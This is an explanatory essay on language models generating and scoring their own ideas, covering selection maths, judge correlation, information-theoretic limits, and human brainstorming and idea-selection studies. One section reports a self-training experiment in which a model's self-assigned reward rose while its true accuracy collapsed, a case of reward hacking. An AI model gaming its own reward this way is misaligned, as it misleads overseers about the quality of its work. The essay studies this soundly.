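# Can a Language Model Improve Its Open-Ended Reasoning by Generating and Judging Its Own Ideas?

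## What a generate-and-judge loop is and how much a judge can add

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a suitable prompt, it will write an essay, a proof or a research hypothesis, and writing a hundred of them takes little compute. The same program can also read a hypothesis and score it out of ten. In a generate-and-judge loop, the model produces candidates, evaluates them itself, and then selects among them, revises them or learns from them, usually over several rounds. Researchers have built such loops to answer mathematics problems, improve prose, propose scientific hypotheses and make training data for later models.

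The idea rests on a guess that a model may recognise a good output more reliably than it produces one. This guess is easy to test on arithmetic problems, which have an answer key. It is harder to test on open-ended tasks, such as proposing a hypothesis or writing an essay, which have many acceptable outputs and no single reference answer. For these tasks, it helps to distinguish true quality from judged quality. True quality is how good an output is by an outside measure, such as expert readers' marks or the result of the experiment that a hypothesis calls for. Judged quality is the score the model gives its own output. A loop selects for judged quality, so it raises that score almost automatically, but true quality may rise by a different amount or not at all.

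Self-judging means that a model, or a copy of it, evaluates the model's own output. An outside signal is information about quality that does not come from the model, such as a test result, an experiment, a proof checker, a retrieved source, or a human verdict or label. Many systems that people describe as self-improving use an outside signal, such as a test suite or a search engine, and part of their improvement is due to that signal.

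### How one model can both write and mark

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and everything written so far, and a random draw from those probabilities fixes the next token. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, write this as

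next token ~ π( · | prompt, tokens so far),

where π stands for the model. Each draw affects all the later ones, so a different third word can lead to a different essay. A setting called temperature controls how far the draws stray from the likeliest token. At temperature zero the model takes the likeliest token every time, a hundred requests return much the same text, and a judge has nothing to choose between.

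The model scores a candidate the same way it generates one, except that the prompt now contains the candidate and a question about it. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes three common ways of asking. The prompt can ask for the label "Correct" or "Incorrect", and the probability the model gives to "Correct" is the score. It can ask for a written justification followed by a mark from 1 to 10. Or it can show two candidates and ask which is better, with a knockout tournament of these comparisons to choose one winner. For open-ended answers, the prompt often includes a rubric, a list of separate criteria against which the model scores the answer.

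The same model writes and judges, but as judge it sees the finished text, perhaps with a rival text next to it. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, give different reasons why this can help for different kinds of output. Facts are easier to recognise than to recall, so a model that cannot name a capital may still recognise the right name when a question offers it. When they trained models from four families on invented facts, the models learned to verify a fact before they could produce it. For computation, checking a solution can take far less work than finding one. In matters of taste, people recognise great prose they could never write, and models can prefer a stronger model's output to their own.

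Open-ended ideas draw on all of these. A hypothesis contains facts and inferences that a careful reader can check, but whether it is promising or interesting is a matter of taste, where, as Davidson and colleagues point out, outputs are hard to measure objectively. So the case that judging is easier than producing is weakest for the part of an idea that people most want judged. Even with plain facts, models can fail at recognizing the right answer when they succeed at producing it. In the same experiments, after further training replaced an old fact with a new one, the models produced only the new answer but still accepted both when asked to verify them.

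### Selecting, revising and training

In best-of-N selection, the simplest form of the loop, the model produces N candidates and keeps the one the judge scores highest. Selection doesn't change the candidates, so the result is one the model could have written by chance on its first attempt.

Revision works on one output. The model criticises its draft, rewrites it, and may then criticise the rewrite. This can produce text that the model would rarely write in a single attempt, but it can also spoil a good draft. On questions with a known answer, both effects can be measured. The recovery rate is the share of wrong answers that revision corrects, and the harm rate is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. The more accurate the first answers are, the lower the harm rate must be for revision to help. For example, if 80% of first answers are right and revision recovers a fifth of the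 wrong ones, a harm rate of 5% cancels the gain.

The loop can also train the model on its own scores, usually through reinforcement learning, which makes higher-scoring outputs more likely. This can lead to reward hacking, where the score rises without the quality it was meant to measure. Shafayat and colleagues rewarded a model for giving whichever answer was most common among its own 32 attempts at a mathematics problem. At first, accuracy on separate test problems rose about as fast as in training on the true answers. On one set of training problems, the self-assigned reward later jumped while accuracy collapsed, and the model had begun giving nearly the same final answer to every problem.

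A mistaken verdict matters more in some of these forms than in others. In selection, it results in one bad pick. In a revision loop, it shapes the next draft, and in training, the model learns from it.

### The generation-verification gap

Song and colleagues proposed a measure of what a judge contributes, the generation-verification gap. It is the gain in true quality from letting a model's own judgement reweight or select among its outputs, compared with taking an output at random. For a single prompt, let p(y) be the probability that the model writes output y, u(y) the true quality of y, and w(y) the weight that y receives from the judge, for instance 1 if its score passes a threshold and 0 if not. Then

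gap = Σ p(y) w(y) u(y) / Σ p(y) w(y) − Σ p(y) u(y).

The first term is the average true quality of what the judge keeps, and the last is the average true quality of everything the model writes. Suppose four essays have true qualities of 2, 4, 6 and 8, an average of 5. A judge that keeps the 4 and the 8 leaves an average of 6, so the gap is 1. A judge that keeps the 2 and the 6 leaves an average of 4, so the gap is −1 and the loop would have done better without the judge.

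The formula simplifies to the covariance of w and u divided by the average weight. The gap is therefore positive exactly when the judge's weights are positively correlated with true quality across the model's own outputs. So a judge may easily tell a professor's essay from a schoolchild's and still be useless for ranking a hundred essays by one model, all fluent and of similar length. A positive gap is not guaranteed, and Song and colleagues found none in the smallest models they tested.

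### Best-of-N selection with an imperfect judge

For best-of-N selection, we can calculate how large the gap can be if we assume that true quality Q and the judge's score J are jointly normal with correlation r. Both are measured in standard deviations from their averages over the model's outputs to one prompt. The correlation r is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge whose scores are unrelated to quality.

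Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, give a short proof of what follows. Joint normality lets one write the quality of each candidate as

Q = r J + √(1 − r²) Z,

where Z is a standard normal variable independent of J. It stands for everything about quality that the score misses. The judge picks the candidate with the highest J and looks at nothing else, so the pick is neither better nor worse than average in Z, and the expected value of Z for the pick is zero. What remains is

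expected true quality of the pick = r × expected maximum of N standard normals.

*Sampling headroom is not selection gain* (2026), a study of video models, states the same result as a proportion. For every N above 1, the judge achieves a fraction r of the gain a perfect judge would achieve.

The expected maximum has no simple exact formula, but *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* tabulates it as 1.54 for N = 10 and 2.51 for N = 100. For larger N, *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives the approximation (0.2069 ln(ln N) + 0.942)⁴, which is good up to N = 100 million and comes to 3.24 for N = 1,000. The numbers below, in standard deviations, compare a judge at r = 0.3 with one at r = 0.4.

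| Ideas (N) | Judge's score for its pick | True quality, r = 0.3 | True quality, r = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.97 | 1.30 |

Even a rather poor judge, with r = 0.3, gives a real gain. From 100 ideas, it picks one that is on average 0.75 standard deviations better than a random idea, and an idea at that level beats about 77% of what the model writes. With 1,000 ideas, the average gain rises to 0.97 standard deviations. The judge's standardised score for its own pick rises from 2.51 to 3.24, more than three times as much as true quality does. The scores would be the same if r were zero and true quality did not improve, so a rising self-assigned score is no evidence that the ideas are improving.

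A modest improvement in the judge can raise quality more than a large increase in the number of ideas. At N = 100, raising r from 0.3 to 0.4 lifts true quality from 0.75 to 1.00, while generating ten times as many ideas with the original judge lifts it to 0.97. Reaching 1.00 with the original judge would take about 1,400 ideas. Matching the quality that a perfect judge achieves with ten ideas would take roughly four million ideas at r = 0.3.

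The reason is that the expected maximum grows very slowly, in the long run like √(2 ln N). Reddy and Karmakar derive from this that an imperfect judge needs N^(1/r²) candidates to match a perfect judge with N. They warn against using this formula at ordinary sizes, where it overstates the number needed. For r = 0.5 and N = 10, the formula gives 10,000 candidates, while calculating directly from the expected maximum gives about 570. Either way, once a loop has a hundred or so candidates, working on the judge usually helps more than working on the generator.

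### Random noise and shared error

Averaging several of the judge's scores for the same idea can raise r without an outside signal. Each score is partly random, so the same idea may get a 6 on one reading and an 8 on the next, and averaging removes some of that variation. It does not remove a mistake that the model makes on every reading, and the generator has often made the same mistake. If a model has wrongly learned that some enzyme breaks down a certain protein, it will propose hypotheses that depend on this error and then rate them as sound. A shared error is a mistake or taste common to the generator and the judge, so that the judge approves what the generator gets wrong. Shared tastes can cause self-preference, which is a model's tendency to score its own output, or text that resembles it, above its true quality.

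The simplest way to put this into the model is to write

score = true quality + shared error + noise,

with the three parts independent of each other. If the loop averages k verdicts on each idea, the variance of the noise falls to 1/k of what it was and the shared error stays put, so that

r = (deviation of true quality) / √(variance of true quality + variance of shared error + variance of noise / k).

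Suppose true quality and shared error each have a standard deviation of 1, and the noise in a single verdict has a standard deviation of 2. One verdict gives r = 1/√6, or 0.41. The mean of 16 verdicts gives 1/√2.25, or 0.67. Averaging more verdicts cannot raise r above 1/√2, or 0.71.

With 100 ideas, the move from 0.41 to 0.67 raises the pick from 1.02 to 1.67 standard deviations. A loop that took only one verdict per idea would need about 27,000 ideas to match that. Asking for more verdicts beyond sixteen adds almost nothing, because sixteen reduce the judge's error only as much as four fully independent verdicts would, and an unlimited number would reduce it only as much as five. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), which analyses how to divide computation between producing and checking, also treats repeated calls to a judge about one candidate as not independent.

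True quality and shared error have the same spread in this example and affect the score in the same way, so selection favours them equally. When a judge uses 16 verdicts to pick the best of 100 ideas, the winner is on average 1.67 standard deviations above the mean both in true quality and in whatever the model wrongly likes. A loop that builds its next round on the winner therefore carries forward the error along with the quality.

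Measurements on current models suggest that a panel of different models would only partly avoid this problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judge models were worth only 2.0 to 2.4 independent ones because their errors were correlated, and that the best single judge did better than the panel. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different companies were about as correlated as judges from the same company. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions, and those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. These models were answering questions, not judging each other's work, but a judge that would have given the wrong answer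 itself is poorly placed to reject it. A model and its own copy presumably share even more errors than models from different companies do.

### What the normal model leaves out

The formula gives gains in standard deviations of the model's own output. If a model's hundred ideas are all about equally good, 0.75 of a standard deviation is a very small improvement, and if they all contain the same mistake, no choice among them removes it. The derivation also assumes that the candidates are independent draws, which near-copies are not. If 100 ideas are really ten ideas in ten wordings each, and the judge gives every wording of an idea the same score, the expected gain at r = 0.3 is 0.46, as for N = 10, instead of 0.75. Such repetition is probably common, since *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* cites earlier work that found strikingly homogeneous outputs on open-ended tasks, both within and across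 model families.

Normality matters most at the top of the ranking. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) points out that with N = 64, about half of the picks come from the top 1% of the judge's scores, so a judge that is accurate on average can still be inaccurate among the top-scored outputs, the only place where selection uses it. The paper also works out what happens as N grows, assuming that true quality has an upper limit and that the judge's errors are independent of true quality. If the errors are normal, the pick keeps improving towards the limit. If they follow a Laplace distribution, which produces extreme errors more often, the pick improves only up to a plateau. If they are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not vanishingly rare, the pick eventually falls back to the quality of a random output.

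An idea can get an extremely high score because it is excellent or because the judge greatly overrated it. If the judge's errors are normally distributed, then among large errors, a slightly larger one is much less likely than a slightly smaller one. Even a modest advantage in quality therefore makes an extreme score far easier to reach, and the winners tend to be good. If the errors are heavy-tailed, an error of 20 is hardly less likely than an error of 19, so quality makes almost no difference to which idea wins. With enough candidates, the winner is the idea the judge overrated most. Gui and colleagues show that selection can even do worse than random choice if the errors are normal but larger for bad outputs than for good ones.

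In their simulations with strongly heavy-tailed errors, the quality of the pick rose and then fell at all six levels of correlation they tried. Higher correlation delayed and softened the fall but did not prevent it. In real data they found this pattern only rarely, and only in code generation, which is mildly reassuring. But detecting the pattern requires knowing the true quality of the outputs, so all of the real data come from tasks with checkable answers, and we can learn little from them about judges of essays or hypotheses.

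A judge that only accepts or rejects candidates can also raise accuracy only so far. Suppose one candidate in ten is correct, and the judge accepts 90% of correct candidates and 20% of wrong ones. Out of 100 candidates, it accepts 9 correct and 18 wrong, so an accepted candidate is correct one time in three. Generating more candidates makes it more likely that the judge accepts at least one, but doesn't change that fraction. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* proves more generally that false acceptances barely affect the loop when there are few candidates but limit its performance when there are many.

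Reddy and Karmakar tested the normal model on real self-judging. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote up to 48 programs for each of a set of Python exercises, then scored them by reading the code without running it. Unit tests, hidden during both writing and scoring, measured true quality. The judge's pick achieved 0.84 of what a perfect judge would have achieved with two candidates, and 0.73 with 32. The judge helped, but its share of the perfect judge's result fell as candidates were added, whereas the normal model predicts a constant share. With a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share went from 0.86 to 0.82, a drop too small to distinguish from chance.

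The linear correlation between the weak judge's scores and the test results was only about 0.12, so the formula would have predicted a far worse outcome than the one measured. The judge's scores were coarse and bunched near the top, which lowers a linear correlation but has little effect on the ranking, and selection depends only on the ranking. Estimating r from ranks and using the actual distribution of true quality reduced the typical prediction error to about 4%. Making a judge uniformly stricter doesn't improve selection, because it lowers the scores without changing which candidate ranks first.

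They also searched 32 programs, none written to deceive the judge, for the one that the judge overrated most. On average, its score exceeded its true quality by 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1. They needed the test results to find that program, so the figure does not describe what the judge would normally pick, but it does show that badly overrated candidates occur in ordinary samples.

### Can a closed loop create information?

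All of this takes for granted that the judge's r is above zero, that is, that the model's scores contain something about quality which its outputs do not already show. A sweeping objection holds that a loop without an outside signal can gain nothing of the kind. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, give it a formal shape for loops that train. Let X be what the model is trying to get right and P the model's parameters at the start of a round. The model generates data from P and some random noise, then trains on the data to get new parameters P′. Mutual information, written I(A; B), measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. A standard theorem, the data-processing inequality, holds that processing a variable cannot increase its mutual information with something else. It follows that

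I(P′; X) ≤ I(P; X).

If generating, scoring and training use no signal about X from outside the model, the new model contains no more information about X than the old one did, however well those steps are designed.

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) also point out, in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, that a model trained to reproduce its predecessor's outputs does best, by the usual training objective, when it copies the predecessor exactly. Generating more text therefore does not, by itself, steer a loop toward improvement. That requires a way to favour some outputs over others, which in a closed loop is the model's own judgement.

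However, a model can contain information that it cannot use at a given moment. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) argues that theorems of this kind assume an observer with unlimited computation. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, started from the rules and a short learning algorithm. In the theorem's sense, its thousands of hours of computation added nothing to the rules. Yet what it learned about openings, tactics and the value of pieces was new to everyone, because no observer could do that computation themselves.

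Zenil and colleagues accept the inequality and make the same reply with a toy example. A list of n positions holds a single 1 and otherwise zeros, and the task is to say where the 1 is. The list settles the answer completely. A reader with time to inspect only b positions learns, on average,

log₂ n − ((n − b)/n) × log₂(n − b) bits.

For a list of 1,024 positions, that is 0 bits before the reader inspects any, 5.5 bits after half of them, and the full 10 bits after all of them. The list contains the same information throughout, and the reader gets more of it by inspecting more positions.

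Something similar can happen with ideas. A model may have learned from one paper that a compound blocks an enzyme, and from another that the enzyme drives a disease, yet fail to connect them in a given answer. Sampling many answers and picking one that makes the connection would yield a better hypothesis without adding new information in the theorem's sense. But sampling and scoring can't establish whether the compound helps patients if nothing the model has learned bears on that question.

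The theorem is correct, but it implies less than its proponents sometimes suggest. Wang and colleagues ran a loop in which one model wrote mathematics problems, another solved them, and the solver's most common answer served as the label. Accuracy on held-out problems rose until the fourth of fifteen rounds and later declined. The inequality applied in every round, including those in which accuracy rose. It also cannot by itself predict the decline, because it is equally consistent with accuracy staying level.

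The reply also has a weakness, because its best example is not a case of self-judging. Zenil and colleagues note that a chess program generates its own games but does not decide who has won them. The rules of chess determine the winner, and they don't change as the program learns. No such rules determine whether an essay is good. Computation also doesn't always produce something worth learning. Finzi and colleagues applied three simple rules repeatedly to rows of cells and trained language models to predict the outcome. All three rules took the same amount of computation, but one left hardly anything to learn, another gave output that looked random to the models, and only the third gave rich structure that they could learn bit by bit.

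In the earlier example, the reply applies to the rise from r = 0.41 to 0.67, where repeated readings recover a judgement that the model could already make but that a single reading obscured. The objection applies to the limit of 0.71. That limit is not quite fixed, because some shared errors come from hasty reading rather than missing knowledge, and a judge that works through an argument line by line may find a flaw that sixteen quick readings all missed. Where the model's knowledge is wrong or absent, only an outside signal can raise the limit.

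Reddy and Karmakar show the difference such a signal can make in a deliberately small setting. A simple statistical judge searched for a hidden four-step program by ranking candidates on their surface features. In each of ten rounds, it selected the 32 it ranked highest from 512 candidates. When they ran those 32 and retrained the judge on the results, the true quality of its top choice rose from 0.15 to 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. It fell from 0.15 to 0.13 when they left the judge unchanged.

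## People choosing among their own ideas

Psychologists described human creativity as such a loop long before anyone built one from a language model. In 1960, Donald Campbell proposed that creative thought works by blind variation and selective retention. A thinker produces many ideas without knowing which will succeed, tests them mentally or in practice, and keeps the ones that work. Campbell was drawing on evolution, in which mutations arise regardless of their usefulness and selection then sorts them. If his account is right, much of the quality of a creative result depends on how well people judge their own ideas.

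### Blind variation and the equal-odds rule

"Blind" does not mean random here. The psychologist Dean Simonton has done most to develop the theory, and Simonton (2013), in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, describes each idea by three numbers between 0 and 1: the probability p that the person produces it at the outset, its final usefulness u, and the person's advance knowledge v of that usefulness. Then

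creativity = (1 − p) × u × (1 − v)

sightedness = p × u × v.

If a fully useful idea (u = 1) has p and v both at 0.1, its creativity is 0.81 and its sightedness is 0.01. If p and v are both 0.9, the two values swap. An obvious solution that everyone knows will work is useful but not creative. Much of this follows from the definitions, since increasing p or v raises sightedness and lowers creativity, so the formulas alone don't show how minds work. We need evidence to show that people know little about the worth of their good ideas beforehand.

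Simonton's equal-odds rule, which is easier to test, holds that a creator's successes are, on average, a fixed share of their total output, so their most productive years contain both the most successes and the most failures. Rietzschel (2005), in *From Quantity to Quality*, a doctoral thesis on brainstorming, compares this to flipping a coin, where more flips bring more tails but every flip is equally likely to land tails. The rule also has implications for judgement, because if creators learned to recognise their weak ideas and drop them before anyone else saw them, their share of successes would rise with experience. Simonton has argued that creators are poor at recognising their best ideas and don't get better at it over a career.

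The evidence for the rule is mixed. In two older brainstorming studies that Rietzschel cites, the number of ideas correlated at 0.69 and 0.82 with the number of good ones. These correlations are weaker support than they seem, because good ideas count toward the total and almost any theory would predict that the two rise together. Experimenters can also change the odds that an idea is good. Students whom Rietzschel asked how to improve their lectures had somewhat more original ideas than students asked the broader question of how to improve their education (2.33 against 2.18 on a five-point scale). Kozbelt (2004), in *Creativity Over the Lifespan in Classical Composers*, re-examined the rule and argued that composers' share of successful works does change over a career.

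The main objection to this account is that variation isn't blind. People who tackle a problem usually have some expectation of what will work, and they don't generate a batch of independent candidates and then sort them. Gabora (2013) argues that each of Picasso's sketches for *Guernica* changed the criteria by which he judged the next, so the sketches never competed for selection as animals of one generation do. The standard reply, found in *The Principle of Blind Variation*, is that the knowledge guiding a thinker came from earlier trial and error, with the successes kept in memory.

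The reply seems true, but it defends the theory by placing the blind variation in the past. A composer with thirty years of retained successes may write a good bar at the first attempt, and calling that process blind then tells us little. Gabora's objection also applies better to a painter revising one picture than to someone choosing from a written list of forty suggestions. Most experiments on judgement have put people in the second position.

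### Osborn's advice to judge later

Alex Osborn, an advertising executive, turned the separation of producing and judging ideas into a procedure called brainstorming, which he described in his book *Applied Imagination*, first published in 1953. Participants should produce as many ideas as they can, welcome strange ones, combine and improve on earlier ones, and hold back all criticism until later. Osborn argued that producing more ideas leads to better ones. If one idea in fifty is excellent, a person who produces 20 ideas has about a 33% chance of having at least one excellent idea, and producing 100 raises the chance to about 87%.

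Osborn was right that people who try to produce many ideas produce more good ones, but he wrongly predicted that people would have twice as many ideas in a group as alone. *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) recounts an early experiment in which people brainstormed for 12 minutes, either alone or in groups of four. Four people working alone produced nearly twice as many different ideas between them as a real group did. Many later experiments found the same. The main reason appears to be that only one person in a group can talk at a time, and while the others listen, they can't think of new ideas or they forget the ones they had.

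For decades, researchers concluded from such results that people should brainstorm alone. But a long list is useful only to someone who can find the good ideas on it, and the experiments usually didn't test this because they stopped once the list was complete.

### Twice as many ideas, the same choices

In *Productivity is not enough*, Rietzschel, Nijstad and Stroebe (2006) studied how people select ideas as well as how they generate them. They assigned 138 students at the University of Amsterdam to groups of three. Some groups worked together in one room. In the others, each student worked alone and the experimenters pooled the three lists. Everyone proposed ways to improve teaching in the psychology department and then picked the four best ideas, as a group or individually. Unlike when they were generating ideas, the students had their complete written list in front of them when they chose,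 but they had no new information about the ideas. A trained rater who did not know which groups had worked together scored every idea from 1 to 5 for originality and for feasibility, and a second rater checked a tenth of the scores.

Rietzschel's thesis reports results for 42 groups of three students. Groups whose members worked apart produced 57 different ideas on average, of which 13 were good, meaning that they scored above average on both originality and feasibility. Groups whose members worked together produced 27, of which 4 were good. Yet the two kinds of group chose favourites of about the same originality, around 1.5 on a five-point scale, and about the same feasibility. The favourites were not significantly better than the average idea on the lists they came from, so the equivalent of a language model's generation-verification gap was close to zero.

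The correlations across groups also look like the result of random choice. The number of good ideas a group had produced was almost uncorrelated with the originality of its favourites (r = 0.02) or their feasibility (r = 0.09). The average originality of its whole list did predict the originality of its favourites (r = 0.32), as it would if the students had chosen at random. Yet the students were fairly satisfied with the quality of the ideas they chose, giving an average rating of 6.6 out of 9 after working alone and 7.4 after working together.

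One weakness of the experiment is that the ideas scored only about 1.5 for originality on average. An idea could therefore count as good without being very original, and a skilled judge would have had little opportunity to show that skill.

The experiment also tested Osborn's advice about delaying judgement. All the students knew from the start that they would produce ideas and choose among them. Half of the groups did these as two separate tasks, receiving the instructions for choosing only after they had finished producing, and the other half did them as a single task. In the groups that worked together, the single task cut the rate of ideas from 1.34 to 0.78 a minute. Students working alone were, if anything, slightly faster with the single task, at 2.20 ideas a minute against 1.79. They also went on longer, perhaps because they were more aware that they would need good ideas to choose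 from. The videos showed that every group with the single task finished producing ideas before it started choosing, though it was free to mix the two. So deferring judgement may help largely because it keeps colleagues from judging you while you speak.

In *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea*, Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich (2010) started from the premise that a company would rather have one outstanding idea and 99 bad ones than 100 merely good ones. Their 44 subjects came from a university course in product design and had been trained to generate ideas. In groups of four, they invented products for students, such as sports equipment or things for a dormitory room. Each group used two formats, on different problems. In the team format, members worked together for 30 minutes. In the hybrid format, they worked alone for 10 minutes, ranked their own ideas, and then worked together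 for 20 minutes. After each session, the group had five minutes to agree on its five best ideas.

A panel of 41 business students rated the commercial value of the 443 ideas from 1 to 10, and each idea received at least 20 ratings. Separately, 88 college students rated how likely they would be to buy each product, and each product received at least 44 ratings. The table gives the averages.

| Format and measure | All ideas | Five best according to the panel | Five the group chose |
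|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid, commercial value | 4.79 | 6.03 | 4.63 |
| Hybrid, likelihood of purchase | 4.93 | 6.20 | 4.95 |
| Team, commercial value | 4.52 | 5.18 | 4.77 |
| Team, likelihood of purchase | 4.58 | 5.30 | 4.63 |

Girotra and colleagues estimated each column separately, so small differences between columns mean little, but the main result is clear. Hybrid groups produced 28 ideas each, compared with 12 for teams, and their five best ideas were far better than the teams'. The hybrid groups lost almost all of that advantage when they chose among their ideas. Their choices were no better than the teams' in commercial value, and by either measure were about as good as the average idea on their own lists.

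The rank correlation between the hybrid groups' ordering and the panels' was 0.16 for commercial value and 0.18 for likelihood of purchase, compared with 0.08 and 0.10 for teams. With a correlation of 0.18, the normal model would predict that the top-ranked of 28 ideas is about a third of a standard deviation better than a random one, whereas a perfect judge's choice would be two standard deviations better. Girotra and colleagues conclude that hybrid groups judge better, but the p-value they report for teams implies a sample of only about 50 ranked ideas, too few to distinguish a correlation of 0.08 from one of 0.16. The rankings that individuals made alone, before any discussion, agreed with the panels' better than the rankings of either kind of group did.

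### What people mean by "best"

When asked for the best way to improve their department, the Amsterdam students may have chosen the ideas they most wanted to see happen, while the rater scored originality and feasibility. In the videos, many of the groups spent their discussion complaining about particular teachers and classes, which suggests this explanation is right. The students' choices therefore aren't enough to conclude that people can't judge their own ideas.

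Telling people what to look for did not improve their choices. Rietzschel gave 30 students lists of ideas that other students had written, and told half of them to choose original and feasible ideas. Those students reported using the criteria but chose no better than the rest. In another experiment, 55 students brainstormed alone for 15 minutes and then picked their single best idea. Before picking, some marked the ideas worth considering, and others crossed out the ideas that weren't. Students who crossed out ideas had ten left on average, compared with six for those who marked them. Neither method improved the final choice, and neither did telling students to look for originality and feasibility.

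A larger experiment came closer to an explanation. (It and the one with the 55 students appear to be those that Rietzschel, Nijstad and Stroebe published in 2010.) Eighty-five students read the same 50 ideas, which Rietzschel had chosen to cover the whole range from ordinary to highly original. Half of the students selected the four best ideas and half the four most creative. The 50 ideas had an average originality of 2.18. Those selected as best averaged 1.96, and those selected as most creative averaged 2.78. So people asked for the best ideas tend to choose less original ones than they would by choosing at random.

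Their questionnaire answers fit this. Students who tried harder to choose the best ideas also looked more for feasible ideas (r = 0.64) and for ideas they would like to see put into practice (r = 0.70). Students who looked for creative ideas gave feasibility less weight (2.6 on a five-point scale, against 3.8 for the others) and were less satisfied with their choices. Even so, the ideas they chose without first rating the list were about as feasible as the average idea on it.

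The same instruction seems to help people choose among their own ideas. In a further experiment with 102 students, Rietzschel told some to produce and select original ideas and others to rely on their experience as students. Those in the first group chose an idea that scored about a third of a point higher for originality than their average idea, while those in the second chose one slightly below their average. In *Beyond Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups*, Stroebe, Nijstad and Rietzschel (2014) also summarise the whole line of research as showing that people prefer feasible ideas to original ones.

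Whether this preference for feasible ideas is a mistake depends on what the idea is for. Someone who wants a better timetable may be right to pick an unoriginal suggestion that will work, and nobody tried the students' suggestions to see which improved the department. The preference also doesn't explain what Girotra and colleagues found. Their panels rated commercial value and willingness to buy, on which a practical product can score as well as an unusual one, but the inventors' choices still hardly agreed with the panels' ratings.

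People may also choose poorly partly because their individual judgments are noisy. Rietzschel found that the 85 students' average ratings agreed closely with those of two trained raters, with an agreement coefficient of 0.87 for originality and 0.82 for feasibility, and concluded that students and raters saw the ideas alike. But averaging over 85 people removes most of their individual errors, which remain when one student chooses alone. If those errors were independent, students who each correlated only 0.2 with the trained raters could produce an average that correlated at 0.88.

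People may also be wary of novelty itself. Mueller, Melwani and Goncalo tested this in two experiments with more than 200 students (*The Bias Against Creativity*, 2010; published in *Psychological Science* in 2012). In one, they made some students uncertain by telling them they might receive extra pay through a lottery. They then used a reaction-time test to measure how readily students linked words for creativity, or words for practicality, with good and bad things. The uncertain students said they valued creativity, but on the test they showed a bias against it relative to practicality. In the other experiment, the researchers put some students in a frame of mind less tolerant of uncertainty, and those students rated a novel idea for a running shoe as less creative than other students did.

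These experiments have limited relevance to people choosing among their own ideas. In the second, students rated a single idea that the experimenters supplied, and nobody measured whether the shoe would have sold. The experiments do offer a reason why people might favor feasible ideas most when they are least sure how an idea will turn out, as is usual with new ideas.

Studying the options more carefully does not obviously help either. In Rietzschel's experiment with the 50 ideas, students who rated every idea for originality and feasibility before choosing did not choose significantly more original ideas than students who chose straight away. Blair (2007) found that people were more likely to prefer original and risky ideas when they were under heavy time pressure and had less stringent criteria. The University of Groningen's *People suck at recognizing creative ideas. Here's a way to overcome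 this* describes two experiments by Yuxi Zhu and colleagues in which people picked the six most creative of 18 ideas, and those who followed their intuition did better than those who analysed. A possible explanation for all these results is that people find reasons against an unusual idea more easily than against a familiar one, so longer reflection favours the familiar.

### Are people too attached to their own ideas?

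Another explanation for poor choices is that people are fond of what they have made. In the clearest test, Zhu, Ritter and Dijksterhuis (2020), in *Creativity*, had some people choose among their own ideas and others among a stranger's, and both groups chose equally badly. Rietzschel's students had also failed when choosing from other people's lists. In the experiment by Girotra and colleagues, individuals ranking ideas they had just written came closer to the panels' judgments than groups did, although a group's list consisted partly of other people's ideas. If attachment were the main problem, people should have done better with other people's ideas in each case.

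The best evidence for attachment to one's own ideas comes from a study of circus professionals. Berg (2016) asked 339 of them, from 43 countries, to forecast how much audiences would like new acts. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Who's the Better Judge of a Good Idea*, 177 were performers, 120 were managers and 42 did both jobs. They and 150 laypeople each judged ten videos from a pool of 100, and their forecasts were compared with the reactions of more than 13,000 audience members. Roberto (2016), in *Who Judges Creative Ideas Well... and Who Doesn't*, reports that neither an act's creators nor managers predicted its success well, and that the creators' peers predicted it better. CU Management, a trade magazine, adds that creators overestimated how well their own videos would do.

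Berg's result is compatible with the one by Zhu and colleagues because they concern different tasks. A performer who overrates all of their own acts by the same amount will make poor forecasts, and will lose out when a theatre has to choose between their act and a rival's, but could still rank their own acts correctly. Zhu and colleagues tested choices within one list, where overrating every idea equally makes no difference. Attachment can distort that kind of choice only if people are fonder of some of their ideas than of others, for instance because one took more work, and these experiments show little evidence of that.

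Berg also found that the creators' advantage over managers came largely from being better at recognising the value of novel acts, which doesn't fit the idea of a general bias against novelty. Berg followed this up with a laboratory experiment and attributes the difference to practice in coming up with ideas, which managers mostly lack because their job is to evaluate them. In this comparison, producing ideas makes people better judges of other people's work, but not of their own.

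### Knowing how good one's ideas are

Psychologists call this ability creative metacognition. In *Self-perceptions of creativity do not always reflect actual creative performance*, Pretz and McCollum define it as knowing one's creative abilities and recognising when to apply them, and describe the evidence on whether people judge their own creativity accurately as mixed. The findings probably differ partly because researchers measure different things. Someone can know they are more inventive than most of their colleagues without knowing which of their ten suggestions is best. A questionnaire about how creative people think they are measures the first kind of knowledge, but only the second helps them choose among their ideas.

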